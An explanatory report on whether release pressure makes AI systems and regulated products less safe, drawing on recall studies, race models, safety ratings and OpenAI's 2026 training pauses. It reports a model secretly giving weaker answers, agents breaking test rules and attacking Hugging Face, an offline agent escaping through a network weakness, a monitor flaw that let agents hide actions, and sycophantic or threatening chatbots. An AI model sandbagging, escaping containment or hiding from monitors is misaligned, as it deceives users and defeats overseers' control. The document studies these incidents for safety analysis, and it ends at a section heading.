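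Before the government's order, Anthropic had already reversed one of its own decisions about Fable 5. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests related to building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. After developers protested, the company apologised within two days and promised to notify users whenever it applied the restriction. The problem was a choice Anthropic later regretted, so more time for testing would have helped only if someone had asked developers what they thought of it.

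### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. No customer product was involved, so this was not a withdrawal, but it shows that warnings help little unless someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents breaking the test's rules about a month before an automatic alert on 27 June. Staff on duty looked into the alert and decided the test could continue. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither report attributes the decision to continue to a deadline.

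### What post-mortems leave out

Companies write most of these accounts themselves and choose which failures to describe. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the bugs had justified an exception. Post-mortems are therefore more likely to cover faults that many users noticed than those that an engineer quietly reversed.

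A company's choice of which withdrawals to explain could distort the evidence in either direction. A company might reverse 50 changes in a year, 20 of them because someone rushed, and explain only the five that attracted the most complaints. If rushed changes fail more visibly, perhaps four of those five will be rushed ones. If the company avoids publishing embarrassing explanations, perhaps none will be. A reader who sees only the five can't tell that rushing caused 40% of the reversals.

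Companies also have reasons not to admit haste. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and an admission that it hadn't waited for a safety test could help the plaintiffs. A technical cause is safer to publish, and it is easier to establish than the effect of a deadline because engineers can reproduce a bug. The absence of deadlines from these post-mortems is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

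The GPT-4o case gives some idea of how much a company's own account can omit. In its first explanation, which Willison called "relatively thin", OpenAI mainly said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer version, it added the missing test and the overruled testers. Outside reporters added the importance of users returning daily, the employees' discussion of sycophancy and the flattery in the restored model. The reporters spoke to dozens of people who might have known of a rushed schedule, but did not uncover one. The lack of evidence for a deadline is therefore more informative here than in the other cases, where the company is the main source.

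David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the discussion has to go beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. His criticism is general and doesn't show that any particular report was wrong.

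Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages and test schedules. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its AI systems in 80 incidents. The incidents might not involve released products, but the case could show how typical the published accounts are, since few companies would publish a long post-mortem on each of 80 incidents.

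In the table below, "none reported" means only that none appears in the accounts. Repair times run from the start of the release to the fix or reversal, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Date to meet | Shortcut or old debt | Gap in testing | Who noticed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | none reported | sycophancy tests still unfinished | no launch test for sycophancy | expert testers before launch, then users | about 5 days, but the restored model also flattered users |
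| Grok, 2025 | Grok 4 launch was near, but no link shown | retired instructions left in the system | not explained | xAI staff, by its own account | 16 hours to shutdown |
| Claude routing fault, 2025 | none reported | none reported | no continuous tests on the live service | users | 30 days to first fix, 44 to reach every platform |
| Claude's stray characters, 2025 | none reported | none reported | no test for unexpected characters | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 8 days |
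| Claude's word-choice fault, 2025 | none reported | workaround from December 2024 hid a deeper bug | tests not sensitive enough | Anthropic, then users of Opus 3 | about 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | none reported | deliberate trade-off | tests did not predict users' reaction | users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | none reported | none reported | tests missed a fault in resumed sessions | users | 15 days |
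| Claude Code, word limits, 2026 | released with Opus 4.7, but after weeks of tests | none reported | first set of tests too narrow | users complained, then wider tests found the cause | 4 days |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | next model already in training | stray reward signal, then a workaround | no early check for the habit | users and staff | about 4 months to retire the Nerdy personality; GPT-5.5 still needed a workaround |
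| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | none reported | none established | none established | Amazon researchers | 19 days from suspension to return |

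## Do recalls of regulated products follow deadlines and investor pressure?

AI developers choose which failures to explain in public, but makers of medical devices, drugs and cars have less choice because authorities keep public records of their recalls and safety warnings. Researchers can use those records to compare hundreds of products, including some that contain AI. The records seldom include how hurried anyone was, so researchers have used stand-ins for pressure, such as a stock market listing, a review deadline or an earnings forecast.

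### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 devices in the recall database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2024. Nearly all had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require a new trial on people. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, or 6.3%. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, which gave 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

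Of the 182 events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This could be a sign of hasty launches, but short follow-up explains part of it, because any recall found for a device cleared in late 2023 had to be an early one. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices went without a recall for one year, 93.5% for three and 91.8% for five. The risk of a first recall was therefore highest in the first year, at about 3.4%, and fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Skipped tests would produce this pattern, but so would faults that appear only when many hospitals start using a product.

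Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units.

| | Public companies | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | about 505 | about 445 |
| Recall events | about 167 | about 15 |
| Recall events per device | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Units per recall event | about 10,500 | about 1,500 |

The tenfold difference in events per device probably exaggerates the gap. If five scanner models share one faulty program, a single mistake can produce five events, so a few faulty product lines could account for much of the total.

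The adjusted odds ratio of 5.9 is a better figure because each device counts only once, as recalled or not. It also allows for differences in clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the adjustments made little difference, a ratio of 5.9 would mean that public companies recalled about 10% of their devices and the others about 2%. The 95% interval, 2.4 to 14.6, is wide partly because the other companies recalled so few devices, at most one for each of their 15 recall events.

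### Is investor pressure the cause?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect "investor-driven pressure for faster launches", and say this needs further study. They did not measure how long companies spent on development or whether anyone had promised a launch date. A stock market listing is a poor measure of pressure, since private companies have investors too. OpenAI, for example, is private, but its need to raise money gives it strong reasons to launch.

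Public companies tend to be larger, and their size could explain the gap even if they didn't rush their products. A large manufacturer is more likely to sell whole machines, such as scanners that include AI, while a small one may sell only a program that reads the images. Machines can fail in more ways than programs can. Physical and biochemical hazards accounted for 27 of the 182 events, and a program that only reads images could hardly cause most of those. Adjusting for medical specialty doesn't solve this problem, because radiology includes both scanners and image-reading programs.

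Public companies probably also sell more of each device, since their average recall covered about seven times as many units. Hospitals discover a rare fault sooner when more of them use the product. To separate this effect from poor quality, researchers would need to know how many units were in use, including those never recalled.

Differences in how companies report corrections could also affect the results. The study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A large manufacturer with a legal department may report a correction that a small software firm would send out as an ordinary update. This would make companies that report more carefully look less safe, but nobody has shown how often it happens.

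Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the public-company result had something to do with the 510(k) route. Nearly all the devices used that route, so it can't explain the gap by itself, but public companies might take more advantage of its leniency. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no clinical validation, compared with about 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they don't show which companies test less in general. The odds ratio of 5.9 also remained after adjustment for validation, so a difference in recorded testing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

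A lack of clinical validation is a more direct measure of a shortcut than a stock market listing is. Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied much the same group of products, 903 devices of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate (hazard ratio) of devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect, a slightly lower rate or a rate three times as high.

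The two results are compatible, since 2.8 lies inside the later study's interval. Ren and colleagues also used a statistical model that pulls weak effects towards zero, which makes its estimates conservative when there are few recalls. But their estimate can't confirm the earlier finding. Even a firm link between missing tests and recalls would not show that a deadline was responsible, because a company with plenty of time may still skip a test that the regulator doesn't require.

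### Drug approvals just before a deadline

More convincing evidence would come from a natural experiment, in which outside circumstances put some products under more pressure than others for reasons unrelated to their quality. The FDA's review deadlines for new drugs come fairly close. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide on nine out of ten applications within a fixed time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for standard drugs. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

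In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered before these deadlines. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month of review as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold from its peak. Before the law took effect, there was no such peak in the sixth month of review.

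Carpenter and two other researchers had already compared the safety of these drugs in a 2008 study. It counted a withdrawal or a black-box warning, the prominent safety warning on a drug's label, as a severe safety problem. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction but insisted that the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures. Originally, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. After the correction, the figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 other drugs.

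The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With totals this small, a few drugs can noticeably change the result, and Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings.

The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The paper's standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of any link is very uncertain.

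The pattern might arise because some drugs are harder to review. Suppose reviewers finish 50 easy drugs in eight months and need the full ten months for 50 hard ones. If 4% of the easy drugs and 12% of the hard ones later turn out to be dangerous, approvals near the deadline will look three times as risky even though nobody rushed. But the hardest cases should run past the deadline, and Carpenter and colleagues counted those in the comparison group, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

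In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 result. They said that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounders. After correcting the data and adding plausible confounders, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study. The FDA has an interest in defending its reviews, and Carpenter has an interest in defending his finding, so motives don't settle the dispute. A link that disappears after such changes is fragile, but with so few withdrawals to analyse, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that rushing was harmless.

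The evidence on how a deadline might do harm is also suggestive. In a 2003 government survey cited by Carpenter and colleagues, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Labels tell doctors who should not take a drug and what to watch for, so a rushed reviewer might rightly approve a drug but leave out a warning that would have protected patients.

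### Rushing before December and the holidays

Regulators also seem to rush even when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined thousands of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. In its main international comparison, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month.

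Holidays provide the best evidence that the calendar affects when drugs are approved. Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, but not in other countries. They rose in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year, but not in the United States or the European Union. The supply of good drugs is unlikely to follow each country's holidays. A formal quota is also unlikely to explain the American surge in December, because the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September.

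Drugs approved during these surges later had significantly more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators saved difficult cases for December, but found that drugs approved then were no more novel in their chemistry or function. They also checked whether companies timed their applications to get a lax review. A standard American review takes about ten months, so such companies would apply in February, but applications did not surge then.

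December approvals had even worse safety records in years when the regulator had approved relatively few drugs before December. This fits the researchers' explanation that officials hurry to finish pending work or raise a low total. Seasonal differences between drugs explain the pattern less well, though years with a backlog might differ in other ways.

Reports of harm are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs get more of them, so the researchers adjusted for market size and, in some American analyses, for actual use. They roughly estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, faster reviews could do more good than harm. Even then, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it would make little sense to relax standards only for drugs that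 come up for approval in December. They propose spreading approvals more evenly or reviewing some drugs from busy periods a second time before final approval.

This study is stronger evidence of a link between haste and harm than the disputed evidence on formal deadlines, because it compares several countries and finds surges that follow local holidays. It also suggests that a date can distort a decision even when nobody is punished for missing it.

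### Earnings targets and injuries at work

Investors set a different kind of target by expecting companies to match analysts' profit forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at American workplaces by how close each company came to its forecast. Companies that only just reach a forecast are more likely than others to have strained to do so. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one in 24 workers was injured at companies that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, which makes the injury rate about 12% higher.

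Injuries were higher at companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. This counts against the explanation that struggling companies have more accidents, since the companies that missed should be struggling most. Some of the companies that missed may have pushed their workers just as hard, in which case the comparison understates the effect of pressure.

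The researchers found two likely ways the target led to injuries, since the extra injuries went together with heavier workloads and with cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, which includes training and oversight. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. So pressure seems to do less damage when an injury has an immediate cost to the company.

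Attention from investors can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts following them. Managers at these companies were more likely to discuss safety when they presented results, and chief executives' pay contracts were more likely to include safety clauses. The two findings are compatible because managers may cut the training budget in a tight quarter to meet an analyst's forecast, while the same analyst's questions make a bad safety record harder to ignore. Knowing only that a company faces investor pressure is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

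Both studies measured harm to employees, who are visible to managers and can complain. Neither shows that companies near their earnings targets sell less safe products.

### Cruise and Waymo

A robotaxi's behaviour, like a language model's, depends on trained software that the developer can update. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and the company issued a safety recall.

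Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise tried to show the officials a video of the dragging, but internet problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from the company described what the officials might have missed. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that the robotaxi had caused the accident.

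The lawyers found no intent to deceive (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). They instead blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (OPB, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). Their report called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" (quoted in EV InFocus, *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*). The lawyers did not interview the regulators, so they heard mainly one side.

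The lawyers did not examine whether Cruise had put its cars on the road too soon. They expressly left the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and their criticism of the company's culture concerns what it told officials after the accident. The suspension is also a poor measure of how safe the cars were, because the regulator was reacting partly to what Cruise had left out.

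In *Cruise report*, software engineer Dan Luu wrote that the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. This is one person's impression of the industry. If he is right, other technology companies could make the same mistake when they first answer to a safety regulator, even if they are in no hurry.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has also issued recalls. Waymo and Cruise have both belonged to publicly traded groups, so a stock market listing can't explain any difference between them. A simple count of recalls can't show which was safer, because it doesn't account for how far each company's cars have driven.

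Even recalls per mile would favour the larger company, because when every car in a fleet runs the same software, one fault usually leads to one recall, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 10,000. Injuries should rise roughly in line with the distance driven if the software and the roads stay the same, so serious injuries per million miles on similar streets would be a fairer comparison. That rate would show which cars were safer, but researchers would still need records of launch decisions and test schedules to find out whether haste caused the difference.

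### Which findings apply to language models?

The drug studies are probably the most useful to AI developers, because they concern people who check a finished product before a fixed date, much like a team that runs launch-blocking evaluations. OpenAI's compressed tests of the first GPT-4o left little time to analyse the results, and FDA staff similarly worried about having too little time for outside advice. The AI case is more worrying because an AI developer earns money from the model it is testing, while the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. But the size of the effect on drugs can't be applied to AI, because a reviewer of clinical trials and a tester of chatbots look for different faults.

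Researchers could apply Cohen and colleagues' method to AI by checking whether major models released just before a holiday, a company conference or the end of a quarter needed more corrections than others. Launch dates are public, but corrections would be hard to count because developers don't have to announce changes to hosted models.

The gap between public and private device makers is a poor guide to AI developers. It may come from hardware, sales or reporting habits, which differ greatly between scanners and chatbots. Researchers could test the effect of investor pressure more directly by comparing Anthropic's testing times and withdrawals before and after its stock market listing, which brings quarterly forecasts. They would have to allow for other changes in the same period, including more capable models and new government checks. The study by Bradley and colleagues is a reason not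 to assume that listing will make the company less careful.

If, as in the injury research, earnings pressure does less harm where injuries quickly cost the company money, then legal liability or strict conditions in government contracts might protect testing time at AI developers. This is an inference from factories and shops, and it holds only if someone can connect the harm to the product. Slow harm from a chatbot is harder to trace to a particular version than a crash is to a particular car.

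## Do AI developers under less commercial pressure release more safely, or only more slowly?

If release pressure makes AI less safe, developers that face less of it should release safer models. But a developer can take longer without making its model safer if it uses the extra time for work that doesn't reduce risk. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when a developer can be careful without losing too much, and the delays of 2026 give some idea of what developers do with extra time.

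### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

1. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
2. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
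3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is called enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

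Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8, company B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. A's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If A chose a higher level, B would overtake it. At 0.6, for example, B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 0.5, both options are worth about 0.2 to B, so B gains nothing by cutting its safety to win.

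The next table applies the formula to other cases and gives the chance of a disaster.

| A's lead | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These percentages suggest that a developer can be careful without risking much when it is far ahead or when coming second wouldn't hurt much, though the percentages aren't forecasts. For a company, enmity could stand for the customers and investors it would lose to the winner.

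Adding teams raises the risk of disaster. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chances would be 50% and 80%. Today's developers are closer to the more dangerous case, because public rankings show them who is ahead and by how much.

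In this model, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. A non-profit far behind the leaders does not make a disaster less likely by being careful, unless its example or research changes what the leaders do.

### Objections to the race model

The model has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can make money in second place. It also treats every precaution as a delay, though some make a product easier to sell. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts, for instance, wants one that stays within its instructions.

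Another objection concerns who suffers when something goes wrong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), which treats short and long races separately, assumes instead that developers who skip precautions move faster but bear the risk themselves. Ordinary failures, such as a flattering chatbot, probably fall between these extremes, since users suffer most of the harm and the company loses some of its reputation.

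*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a large shared disaster may not make everyone slow down, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. If a rival would launch an equally dangerous system anyway, a company that waits loses the race and still faces the risk of disaster.

The most important objection is that companies can watch each other and keep adjusting their level of safety in response. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk of a disaster that ends the whole industry. The firm carries on whatever its rival does. Later, another month would add only 3% to profits and carry a 4% risk. Each firm would now rather stop, but only if the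 other stops too, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm that stopped alone would lose customers and still face the risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and follow. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, both may keep going until the disaster happens. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to stop. If each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, neither will stop first. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible.

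Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, but knowing quickly that the rival has stopped usually makes it safer. The exception is at moderate levels of trust, where somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Both models are theoretical and neither was tested on company data, but they give the same practical reason to doubt that one developer's good intentions are enough.

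### Developers with some protection from the market

Several AI developers have no investors, or have arrangements meant to protect them from investors' demands. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, develops the OLMo models. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre built the Apertus model, and more than 1,000 researchers built the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has investors, but said at its 2024 launch that its business model insulated safety from short-term commercial pressure. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic helps choose the company's board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

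| Developer | Release timing | Published safety testing | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 (OLMo) | first model in February 2024, new versions since | tests for toxic language, plus safety tools for other developers | users could easily get harmful text from the first models |
| Apertus | September 2025 | tests for bias, toxic language and harmful answers | may give inaccurate or biased answers, as its developers warn |
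| BLOOM | July 2022, six days after training ended | measurements of bias | may repeat stereotypes and personal information, as its developers warn |
| Safe Superintelligence | no model by the end of 2025 | no released model to test | no released model to examine |
| Anthropic | Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, Fable 5 to the public in June | long reports on each model, with some outside tests | bypassed safeguards, and the faults in Claude Code |
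| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September 2026, to paying users within days | long reports on each model, with some outside tests | the flattering GPT-4o, and agents that escaped their test environment |

BLOOM shows that a developer without investors may still release a model quickly. The team had worked on the project for more than a year and could test earlier versions during training, so releasing the model six days after training ended is not a sign of recklessness. But public projects have deadlines too, such as the end of a grant or of an allocation of computer time.

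Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a developer that can wait, but it offers the least evidence because it has no product. It has had nothing to withdraw and has no safety record, so outsiders can't tell whether its caution has produced a safer system, or whether it has produced a system at all.

### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts judged them on 37 indicators in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table includes three of the areas.

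| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

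The two companies with special governance came first and second, but that is weak evidence that such governance works. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company and scored only slightly below OpenAI. Company structure is also one of the 37 indicators, so companies get some credit for the arrangements the index might be used to evaluate. However, averaging the five grades other than governance leaves the top three in the same order.

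The grades mostly measure what companies publish and promise. Some indicators track whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, signed voluntary commitments or published its instructions to its models. The "current harms" area comes closest to measuring results, as it includes scores on safety benchmarks and each company's record of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta in that area, although Meta ranked above them overall. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its benchmarks probably understate real harm.

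The index gives reasons to doubt that special governance can stop a release. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it criticises Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause, which the company did while its trust was in place. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in about half a year, and Anthropic's stayed the same.

The index concentrates on companies with the most capable models and doesn't include Ai2, Apertus, BLOOM or Safe Superintelligence, which might score badly if it did. Mistral, which publishes models for others to download and modify, told AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a developer can stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is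 hardly possible once the weights are published. But Mistral's openness doesn't explain why it didn't answer the survey or why it has no full safety framework.

### Why the comparison between developers is weak

Even perfect ratings wouldn't isolate the effect of commercial pressure, because the developers differ in too many other ways, most importantly in what their models can do. Suppose one model helps with 10% of requests for a cyberattack, but its help works only once in 1,000 attempts. A second model helps with only 1% of requests, but its help works once in ten attempts. The second model has much better safeguards, yet it leads to ten times as many successful attacks from the same number of requests. A non-profit may therefore be able to release a weak model safely after a few days of testing, while even months of testing might not be enough for a leading company's model.

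Developers also differ in how much they can spend on testing, and few universities could pay for all the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its contents list shows about 70 pages before the tests for catastrophic capabilities. Those pages cover attempts to trick the model, deception of users, mental health conversations and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and they include some outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

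A famous chatbot also has more users and journalists looking for its faults, so a lesser-known one may have fewer known faults only because fewer people have looked.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It used those months to have more than 50 outside experts probe the model and to train the model to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. The wait clearly allowed some safety work, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra time from the effects of other differences between the two models.

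OpenAI tested for months when it was well ahead, and for days or a week after other companies had caught up, which is the pattern Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. The later tests that employees described as rushed came in May 2024 and April 2025. But OpenAI also automated some of its testing and began to release models more often, which could also explain the shorter tests, and three launches are too few to tell these explanations apart.

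A long wait before the official launch doesn't improve safety much if a partner releases the model first. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that threatened some users and declared its love to one. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet officially launched.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, both to test it further and to avoid speeding up competition between developers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and competition sped up anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. By waiting, the company lost its chance to be first. The delay may have made Claude safer, but nobody can compare the released model with the one Anthropic would have released in 2022.

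### Two pauses in training at OpenAI

The delays of 2026 are better documented. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused training of its powerful models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems further from the internet, monitor its models more closely, and test the new safeguards on a smaller scale.

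OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the models it covered. That could easily cost more than the pause, because the pause meant two idle weeks, or about 4% of a year, while the monitoring adds to the computing bill for as long as those models run.

The new safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. The company then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use that gave them access to tools.

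OpenAI seems to have found much more during the second pause, although it lasted 11 days, slightly less than the first. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. After July, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for logging, measurement and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that used one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October without any internet access.

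The result suggests that how a company uses a pause matters more than how long the pause lasts. OpenAI could have discovered in August that the remaining connections were unsafe, but it apparently didn't attack them as hard then. The search used a vast amount of computing power, though OpenAI hasn't published what it cost.

More reassuringly, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity. Outsiders have not confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had done their own review earlier in the year and found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds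 of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

Anthropic and Meta also slowed down. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. These accounts come from the companies themselves and include less detail than OpenAI's about what they learned in that time.

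### Three versions of Astra

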